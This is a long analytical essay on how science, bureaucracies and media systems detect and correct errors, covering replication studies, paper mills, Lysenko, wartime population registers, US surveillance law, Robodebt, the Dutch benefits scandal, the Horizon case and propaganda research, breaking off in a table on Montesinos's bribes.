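In November 2011 a large group of psychologists, the Open Science Collaboration, began repeating 100 published studies. Each team asked the original authors for their materials and had them review the plan, according to Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science*. The results appeared in 2015. About 97 per cent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. Zimmer (2026) reports that fewer than half of 50 cancer experiments held up in a later project.

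Honest researchers can produce such numbers. Suppose they test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, using studies that detect a true effect half the time. They will get positive results for 50 of the true ideas and, by chance, for 45 of the 900 false ones. If journals publish only positive results, nearly half of the findings they publish will be wrong.

The largest test so far, published in April 2026, was part of SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion, 49.3 per cent of the papers replicated. In about 10 per cent, the replication found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original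 papers to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6 per cent to about 1 per cent.

This does not mean that half the papers were false, because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results, some of which would shrink on a second try even if the effect were real. The success rate also depended on how success was scored, ranging from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across thirteen methods.

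Outsiders often cannot check a paper's results because they lack the data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. Re-analysis gave at least roughly the same result for 91 per cent of the tested papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but for only 38 per cent of those whose data researchers had to rebuild from public sources. Careful authors may be more willing to share, so openness is not necessarily the cause of the difference.

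Experts are fairly good at spotting weak findings. In SCORE, the two groups of people who predicted which papers would replicate were right about three-quarters of the time.

### Whether scientists act on failed replications

Experts may publish and cite weak findings even if they can spot them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three replication projects. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12 per cent of later citations mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, though their data cannot show this.

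Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by an estimated 5 to 9 per cent, too little to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate, and found that their citations declined by an average of 14 per cent over 14 years, with the decline growing over time. The two results are compatible, because a small sample can miss a slow decline. Even by the larger estimate, papers that fail to replicate keep most of their citations.

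Psychologists, like the magistrates of Paris, changed their procedures more than their beliefs. Von Hippel, in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, writes that after 2015 a growing number of journals began to require researchers to state their hypotheses in advance, use adequate samples, and publish their data and code. SCORE cannot show whether these rules work, because the papers it covers date from 2018 or earlier.

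### How long retractions take

Retraction seems to have more effect than a failed replication, though the evidence conflicts. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* reviews research showing that scientists quickly stop citing retracted work and become warier of other papers by the same people. But Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* also covers a 2026 study of 151 papers that found no change in citation rates. Some of those papers had received only notices milder than a retraction, which may explain part of the difference.

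*Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 articles. The median was 640 days, the mean was 1,045 days, and the slowest retraction took 81 years. Journals took longer to retract articles for serious misconduct, such as invented data, perhaps because guilty authors have more reason to resist.

Much of the delay in retracting a paper can come after someone has raised a concern. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* gives figures from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. For 20,784 papers that drew comments before their retraction, the median time between the first comment and the retraction was ten months.

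Journals can act faster when many people are watching. In May 2020, Mehra and colleagues published a study of Covid-19 patients in a medical journal. Other researchers questioned the hospital data behind it, and the journal retracted the paper in June. Joëts and Mignon found that it had been cited 1,872 times by February 2025, although some of those citations were probably warnings about it.

The speed of retraction also varies by publisher. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found that the median lag ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 4.3 years at PLoS, a publisher of open-access journals. However, the database used in the study labels 9,526 of IEEE's retractions as giving little or no information. Readers of those notices learn that a paper is unreliable but not why, which makes it hard to find other papers with the same fault.

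### Fraud as a business

These lags leave out bad papers that no journal has retracted. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) mapped 2,213 papers that readers had flagged for sharing images with other papers. Such duplication implies that the experiments did not happen as described, yet journals had retracted only 34.1 per cent of these papers.

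Richardson and colleagues think many of these papers came from paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fabricated research and sell it to researchers who need publications to get a job or a promotion. A mill that can recruit a few editors does not have to fool the others. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, the team flagged 45 editors who had accepted unusually many papers that were later retracted or received comments on PubPeer. They made up 0.25 per cent of the journal's editors and handled 1.3 per cent of its articles, but 30.2 per cent of its retracted articles. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted. One group of these editors sent most of their own submissions to one another.

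Databases of scientific literature can delist a journal as a punishment, and many universities then stop giving credit for publishing in it. Richardson and colleagues studied how a company called ARDA, which guarantees publication in the journals it lists, evaded this penalty. When the database Scopus delisted a group of these journals, ARDA removed them from its website and added others. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Some of the resulting articles have nothing to do with their journals' subjects, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

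Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of scientific papers doubles every 15 years, the number of retracted papers every 3.3 years, and the number of suspected paper-mill products every 1.5 years. If those rates held for six years, the literature would grow by about a third, retractions would multiply by 3.5, and suspected paper-mill products would multiply by 16. Correction through retraction is growing much faster than the literature, but more slowly than suspected fraud.

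Part of this growth may come from investigators looking harder, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. They list 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles, a small number next to the roughly 5.6 million papers that scientists published in 2020 alone. But most experts believe that the vast majority of fake papers remain undetected, and some publishers say that up to one in seven submissions probably comes from a mill.

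### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Corrupt editors weaken scientific criticism, but a state can silence it altogether, as the Soviet Union did in genetics. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, became famous in the late 1920s for treating seeds with cold and moisture, which he said would raise harvests. He later rejected genetics and claimed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. Officials desperate for more grain liked his quick remedies, and false harvest reports made them look more effective than they were.

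Soviet scientists readily detected the error. The plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov and others argued against Lysenko at a public conference in December 1936. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin himself had edited. After that, disagreeing with Lysenko meant disagreeing with the party. Officials closed genetics laboratories and dismissed many biologists, and several geneticists publicly recanted.

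Recovery began after Stalin's death in 1953, but it was slow. In 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership against Lysenko, who lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year. But Nikita Khrushchev, the new leader, also believed in Lysenko and later restored him to the post. Some geneticists kept working in institutes run by physicists, whom the government was reluctant to offend because it needed them for its nuclear weapons. In June 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke at the Academy of Sciences against electing one of Lysenko's allies, and the members rejected the candidate in a secret ballot.

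Khrushchev fell from power that October. Early in 1965 Lysenko lost his post as director of the Institute of Genetics, and a commission then found that he had misrepresented results from his experimental farm. Genetics soon returned to Soviet schools, more than 28 years after the 1936 conference.

The Academy's vote shows that a scientific body can recover some independence inside a dictatorship, but Lysenko kept his institute until his patron lost power. The rival-power account explains this better than the institutional one. Physicists could protect geneticists because the state depended on physicists. Foreign biologists, who were beyond Lysenko's reach, kept studying heredity, so Soviet scientists had a working science to return to.

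### A conference changes its rules for AI

Scientific criticism also depends on reviewers having time to read. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The committee for the 2027 conference says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. It feared that there would be too many submissions to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that some speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

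The 99-member committee adopted several rules by vote and called them experiments. No author may appear on more than five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names, and the organisers post them publicly. The committee wanted authors to stand behind complete work. Public posting also lets reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use AI too, and both must disclose how.

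Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, so a correct proof can fail. The video tests whether a person understands the paper, but not whether the paper is right, since a fluent speaker can explain a false proof. Publishing authors' names may also lead reviewers to favour people they have heard of.

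The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. As an illustration, if each paper needed three readings and committee members did them all, each member would read about 50 papers, compared with 24 for 800 submissions. The cap may have prevented even more submissions, but it did not keep the workload near its old level.

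Other fields are responding similarly. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) also cites AI as a reason for limiting submissions. STOC changed its rules within one annual cycle, far faster than most journals retract a bad paper. It could act this quickly because the people who wrote the rules were the ones with too much to read, and they needed approval only from the conference's own steering committee. STOC will announce its accepted papers on 1 February 2027.

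## Bureaucracy: whether law can restrain a state's records

Unlike STOC's committee members, government officials rarely suffer from mistakes in the files they keep, and the people who do suffer often cannot see those files. The German sociologist Max Weber explained in *Economy and Society* (1922) that files give officials so much power because an outsider can match their technical training but not their "official knowledge", the facts they collect through their work. A new minister depends on officials for those facts, and so does a member of parliament who wants to criticise those officials.

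Weber thought officials protect this advantage by keeping more secret than their work requires. In essays from the First World War, he proposed giving the German parliament the right to inspect files and question officials under oath. Openness does not remove every danger, because someone else may later take charge of a file that officials kept lawfully and for good reasons.

### Two registers in wartime

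From the late 1930s, Dutch municipalities kept a personal card for every resident, recording the person's address, family and religion. When someone moved, the card was sent to the new municipality. Dutch ministers did care about privacy, and in early 1940 they refused to introduce compulsory identity cards, arguing that these would treat every citizen as a suspect.

Germany invaded that May. The ministers fled to London, parliament stopped meeting, and most civil servants stayed at their desks. Jacob Lentz, head of the inspectorate of population registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Clerks could check the forms against the population register cards they already held. The courts gave no protection. The Supreme Court let the Germans remove its Jewish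 president, Lodewijk Visser, and ruled in January 1942 that Dutch judges could not review the occupiers' decrees.

The Germans and their collaborators murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) argues that the register contributed to the Dutch figure. The register cannot explain the whole gap, because the SS also faced fewer constraints in the Netherlands. In March 1943 resistance fighters disguised as policemen bombed the Amsterdam register, but they destroyed only about 15 per cent of the cards. By then, trains had been taking Jews to the camps for eight months.

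The United States kept its elections, courts and newspapers throughout the war, but officials there misused records too. A 1929 law forbade the Census Bureau to share information about any identifiable person. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans, in some places down to the city block. The law allowed this because the counts named no one, but a soldier who knew that eleven Japanese Americans lived on a block could find them without a list of names. The army removed about 120,000 people from their homes, roughly two thirds of them US citizens.

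In March 1942 Congress also lifted the ban on sharing individual records, through the Second War Powers Act. Seltzer and Anderson reported in 2007 that the bureau had used this power in August 1943, when it gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry around Washington. The bureau had long denied handing over names. Congress let the exception lapse in 1947. In 1988, 46 years after the removals, it apologised for the internment and paid each survivor $20,000, but many internees had already died.

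A foreign army overrode the Dutch safeguards, while Congress removed the American one by an ordinary vote. In both countries the data outlasted the rules that had made it seem safe to collect. If the Dutch card had left out religion, the occupiers would have had to rely more on people identifying themselves.

### Congress and the intelligence agencies

In the United States, correction began in March 1971, when activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the New York Times that the CIA had kept files on thousands of Americans. A Senate committee under Frank Church then spent 1975 and early 1976 reading files and questioning officials, roughly as Weber had recommended.

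The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained copies of millions of telegrams. The FBI had once listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency, and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. Congress had funded all these agencies for decades without finding this out.

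The Privacy Act, which Congress passed in December 1974 after Watergate, bars federal agencies from keeping secret systems of records and generally from disclosing a person's record without consent. But agencies can share records without consent for a "routine use", and each agency writes its own list of routine uses. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 set up a court to approve wiretaps aimed at spies and foreign powers. The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused 11 of about 34,000 applications. It was less lenient than this figure suggests, because it also made the government amend some requests, but its judges had little way of learning what an application left out.

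After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the NSA to bypass the court. The New York Times held back its story about the programme for roughly a year at the government's request, and published it in December 2005. Congress responded to the disclosure in 2008 by legalising much of the surveillance and giving the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

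Section 702 of the 2008 law lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations challenged it, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in February 2013 because they could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications. Only the NSA could have supplied that proof, so secrecy kept them both from detecting any surveillance and from challenging it in court.

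Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a secret court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the bulk collection of call records was illegal, and Congress ended it that year, 14 years after the programme began but only about two and a half years after the disclosure. Prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage, and he has lived in Russia ever since. He had also copied files on foreign operations, which the government says did serious damage, but his case still gave others reason to think that reporting was unsafe.

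Section 702 remained in force, and the FBI may search the messages collected under it for information about Americans. A FISA court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, including some about protesters and political donors. In 2024, an amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote.

The law then lapsed in June 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to those searches. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported that Democrats turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026) reported that seven Senate Republicans also voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal. This resembles Madison's mechanism more than Popper's, since politicians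 refused a power to a rival they distrusted.

The surveillance has continued despite the lapse. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) explains that existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. In November, supporters hoped to renew the law before the newly elected Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to renew the law quickly because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different version. The expiry date has at least forced Congress to argue about the law in public, which no court had done.

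### Federal databases since 2025

A new kind of dispute arose under the Privacy Act in 2025, when the White House set out to combine records that agencies had kept apart. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump created, sought access to Social Security files, which include earnings, bank details and medical information. A district judge blocked most of this access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed it while the case continued. The judges had relied on inaccurate statements from the government, whose conduct they were supposed to check. In January 2026 the government corrected those statements and admitted that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.

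Tax records have stronger protection, under a law that Congress passed after the Nixon White House tried to use such records against its enemies. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 people. A district judge halted the sharing that November. In February 2026 an appeals court in a separate case declined to block the underlying agreement, so the courts had not settled how far the protection reaches.

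President Trump also removed officials whose job was to find such problems. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The court thus completed the decision step of the loop but not the enforcement step. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews programmes such as Section 702, and left it without a quorum. A judge found those removals unlawful too, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July 2025.

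### The German census judgment

West Germany planned a census for April 1983. Its questions were ordinary, but the law let local authorities compare the answers with their population registers and correct the registers. More than a thousand people, including the Hamburg lawyers Gisela Wild and Maja Stadler-Euler, filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court. The court stopped the census two weeks before it was due, and in December it struck down the provision that allowed the comparison.

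The judges recognised a right to informational self-determination, which means that people may in principle decide who uses information about them and for what. They reasoned that someone who expects the state to record who attends a meeting may stay away. The state could still hold a compulsory census, provided that a clear law fixed the purpose and kept the statistics separate from everyday administration. The census went ahead under a revised law in 1987.

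This correction came before anyone had suffered harm because everyone who would have to fill in the form could bring a complaint, whereas the American plaintiffs of 2013 had to prove that the NSA had already intercepted their communications. The court also based the right on the constitution, so a simple majority could not remove it the way Congress did in 1942. But the German government had published its plans in a statute. Wild and Stadler-Euler could not have challenged a secret programme, and even a constitutional right protects people only if the government obeys the court.

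### Three systems that accused the innocent

Ordinary administration can do as much damage as secret state surveillance when officials trust a computer's record over a person's word, as they did in Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by taking a person's annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed unemployment benefit for six months. The system assumed an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when the person truthfully reported none, and calculated a debt. Recipients had to disprove the debt with payslips that might be five years old. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that the method was unlawful. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled the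 same way, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Each ruling covered only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish them.

In the Netherlands, tax officials investigating childcare benefits demanded back families' whole allowances, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over minor mistakes such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A risk-scoring model also used nationality to help choose whom to examine. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, began contesting the decisions in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her superiors set the memo aside.

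The British case did the gravest harm to individuals. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. The Post Office required the subpostmasters who ran the branches to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them itself. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports hundreds of wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015. By early 2004 an independent expert in a county court case had found the system defective, but the Post Office settled that case and kept prosecuting subpostmasters. In 2013 its own barrister warned that a Fujitsu witness had not told the courts about known bugs.

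The lags below run from the first credible warning to the first remedy that bound the institution in general. Counting from the first harm would lengthen the Dutch and British lags.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | 43,753 recognised parents, a number now in dispute, and their children | More than 900 people convicted, and thousands who repaid false shortfalls |
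| First warning | Late 2014, from department lawyers | 2014, from a parents' lawyer | By early 2004, from a court expert |
| Who forced the correction | Victims and legal aid lawyers in the Federal Court | Parents, their lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament | 555 subpostmasters in the High Court |
| Correction lag | About 5 years, to November 2019 | About 6 years, to 2020 | About 16 years, to December 2019 |
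| Redress to date | About A$750 million in refunds, and settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | At least €30,000 each to 43,301 parents by the end of 2025, with many further claims open | More than £1 billion, and an Act of 2024 quashing most convictions, with claims still open |

### Why officials did not believe the complaints

Each system made the accused prove a negative with records that the institution held or that no longer existed. Subpostmasters could not inspect Horizon's code or see that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Helpline staff often told callers that nobody else had the problem, and callers could not check this because they lacked what Weber called official knowledge.

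In England, a change in the law made computer records harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the rule as too burdensome just as the Post Office was installing its Horizon computer system. Courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless the defendant produced evidence that it was not.

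Officials also misjudged what an accusation proved. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal in a year, and the software flags all 20 but also invents shortfalls for 50 honest ones. It correctly clears 99.5 per cent of the honest branches, yet 50 of the 70 people it flags are innocent. An investigator who thinks only of the 99.5 per cent will assume that nearly all the accused are guilty. The Post Office prosecuted roughly one subpostmaster a week for over a decade and took the convictions as confirmation, much as Kramer's readers took confessions, instead of asking why so many people with clean records had started to steal.

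Financial and political pressures discouraged officials from reconsidering. The Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt in its budget. Dutch members of parliament had demanded a crackdown after gangs defrauded the benefits system in 2013, so the tax authority was partly doing what elected politicians wanted. Officials also saw complaints from people already under suspicion as more excuses.

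### Who did the correcting

Lawyers working for the institutions identified the fault in all three cases, and in Australia and Britain they did so years before the public learned of it. But none could make a superior act on it. Internal checks had failed in the same way before the Challenger launch.

Courts upheld wrongful claims against citizens before they helped correct them. English judges and juries convicted subpostmasters on Horizon's figures. The Dutch Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing recovery of benefits until October 2019. Courts did better once victims stopped appearing one at a time. A subpostmaster tried alone looked like a thief, but 555 of them with the same story, and with investors paying their lawyers, could make the Post Office disclose its records of bugs. In Australia, publicly funded lawyers brought a test case for Deanna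 Amato, a local government employee, and the Commonwealth conceded it in November 2019.

Journalists helped isolated people find one another. A British trade magazine published seven subpostmasters' accounts in 2009, and Dutch reporters worked with members of parliament to obtain documents the tax authority was withholding. Press coverage could still take years to produce action. Most of the British convictions stood until May 2024, when Parliament quashed them after a television drama that January drew a huge audience.

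These cases favour the institutional view in one respect, because poor and scattered people eventually defeated a state. But they had to organise first, as the rival-power view predicts, and the state had little to lose by giving in beyond money and embarrassment. Penalties for those at the top were also light. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government. Scott Morrison, who had taken Robodebt to the Australian cabinet as a minister in 2015, was prime minister by the time it ended.

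### The long repair

Redressing the harm has taken longer than exposing it. In Australia, a judge approved the A$475 million Robodebt settlement for about 125,000 people on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) explains that the 2021 settlement did not reflect evidence that a Royal Commission later uncovered. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

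According to *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026), British claimants still face a slow and adversarial process, and legal costs consumed much of what those in the group lawsuit won. Hyde also counts at least seven suicides, which compensation cannot undo. The correction also had gaps. The benefits department had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and reviews of those cases were still running late in July 2026 (Computer Weekly, *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, 2026).

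The Dutch government chose to compensate victims generously and created a second bureaucracy to do it. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), an official progress report, counts 69,577 parents who had applied by the end of 2025. The average award to recognised victims was about €40,400. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament, puts the cost of the whole operation by then at about €6.9 billion. Only a quarter of that went to these basic payments, and the rest includes debt relief, support for families and administration.

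According to the same answers, courts had ordered the redress agency to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the date 14,083 times, or nearly four times in five. The agency had far more work than it could handle, so the missed dates are weaker evidence of bad faith than defying a court order usually is. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that in September 2026 one route for extra compensation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary who has to speed it up, is the adviser whose memo the tax authority ignored in 2017.

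The agency may also have made the opposite mistake. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people who received compensation were not victims. Whether parents counted as victims depended largely on whether officials had written to them before stopping their benefits. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the claim that the ministry's own records showed many such letters, and that politicians and senior officials blocked their use because they feared looking heartless again. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If NRC's sources are right, officials who had once trusted their records over the parents overcorrected by refusing to look at those records, and both times they ignored colleagues' warnings.

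Some of the worst harm fell on children whom courts removed from families in financial ruin. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that a promised review of all those removals would not happen for now. In a ruling published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm suffered by the children of one affected parent, in a case the children had brought. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about the ruling in parliament on 3 December, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

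## Propaganda: whether checks survive control of the media

The British subpostmasters and the Dutch parents found one another partly through journalists the authorities did not control. A government that controls the main media outlets can keep such victims apart. It can also influence how people vote and leave honest judges and opposition politicians with no way to reach the public. Economists have measured some of these effects in Germany, Rwanda, Peru and China.

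### German radio changes hands

German radio stations mostly avoided politics until 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum on refusing to pay reparations for the First World War. The governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, responded by broadcasting pro-government news and speeches. They gave other parties some airtime but almost none to the Nazis, who appeared on the radio only four times before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March, Nazi officials made 28 appearances and shut out every party except their nationalist coalition partner.

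Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used this reversal in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* to estimate radio's effect on the vote. They calculated signal strength in 958 districts from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. Districts with good reception tended to be richer and more urban, so comparing their votes with those of other districts would not isolate the effect of radio. But wealth is unlikely to explain why the Nazi vote grew more slowly in districts with good reception in 1930 and faster in the same districts in 1933.

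Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9. Five weeks of broadcasting therefore produced about a quarter of the votes they had gained since November 1932, even though they aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

The Nazis and their coalition partner won about 52 per cent of the vote in 1933, so without radio they might have narrowly missed a majority. But the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, needed a two-thirds vote. Hitler got it because the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and the Catholic Centre Party voted in favour. Arrests and intimidation did more than radio to disable parliament.

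Earlier governments had also made radio easier to capture. In the second half of 1932 they put the regional stations under the interior ministry and ordered a daily hour in which ministers could speak. Hitler took over this system when he became chancellor, much as his army later took over the Dutch registers. Keeping extremists off the air worked while democrats controlled the stations, but it left no rule or independent broadcaster to stop Hitler from silencing the democrats.

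By the summer of 1933, the Nazi government had outlawed every other party and closed all the independent newspapers. It took about another year and a half to bring the courts fully under control. Choirs and sports clubs helped the party recruit members, and radio sped up recruitment further in 1933.

Nazi propaganda did not persuade everyone. Adena and colleagues studied how many Jews the regime deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and how many antisemitic letters people sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In places with a long history of antisemitism, such as towns that had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, better radio reception was associated with more deportations and letters. In places with a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, it was associated with fewer of both. If broadcasts had only signalled that the state would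 not punish attacks on Jews, they should not have reduced hostility anywhere. The broadcasts apparently made some listeners think worse of the regime, but by then those listeners had no other party to vote for and no newspaper that would print their objections.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government, and over the next three months soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a radio station that Hutu extremists had founded in 1993, had quickly become the most popular in the country. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. They also made it clear that the new government would not punish the killers.

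Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers, with views from across the political spectrum. Few people in the countryside could read them, so most Rwandans got their news only from radio.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to measure the effect of the extremist radio station RTLM. A hill between a transmitter and a village blocks the signal, so neighbouring villages could have very different reception for reasons unrelated to politics. The study compared RTLM reception in 1,065 villages with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much of a village had reception was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more participants. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, made no measurable difference. This suggests that the content of RTLM's programmes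 mattered, not just access to a radio.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants in the Rwandan genocide, or 10 per cent of the total, to RTLM. The broadcasts drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in villages with reception and another 16,000 in nearby villages, probably because militia members who had heard the broadcasts recruited others.

Earlier research had found a smaller role for the station. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports a 2002 survey of 210 imprisoned perpetrators. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus also notes that the most extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead, although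 the surviving transcripts are incomplete.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a man whose neighbour recruited him could truthfully say that radio had not persuaded him, even if it had persuaded the neighbour. Straus himself concludes that radio had a marginal but real effect, by encouraging some of the most violent people and strengthening the extremists among local leaders.

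Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, challenges the 10 per cent estimate more directly. Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station, not who listened to it. In the median village only a tenth of the land had reception, but Rwandans often listened in groups and could gather wherever the signal was good. Danning's summary for the free-speech organisation FIRE, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, mentions a militia member who listened on the roof of his shop and then told others what he had heard. Danning also tested the statistical model on villages that had not been used to fit it, and found that leaving out radio reception made almost no difference to how well it predicted violence.

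The point about listening is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but random errors in measuring who listened would normally hide an effect rather than create one. The prediction test is also weaker than it seems, because a factor that caused a tenth of the violence may barely improve predictions when villages differ in so many other ways. The evidence supports a limited effect of radio, of uncertain size, but not the popular idea that RTLM turned a peaceful population into killers.

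### What Montesinos paid for each check

Peru kept its elections, opposition parties, courts and private media during most of Alberto Fujimori's presidency, which began in 1990. His security chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, evaded these checks by bribing the people who ran them. Montesinos demanded signed receipts and filmed many of the payments, so that his accomplices could not betray him without exposing themselves.

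*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes Montesinos paid to overcome different checks between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to secure Fujimori a third term.

| Check | Whom Montesinos needed | Approximate bribes per month |
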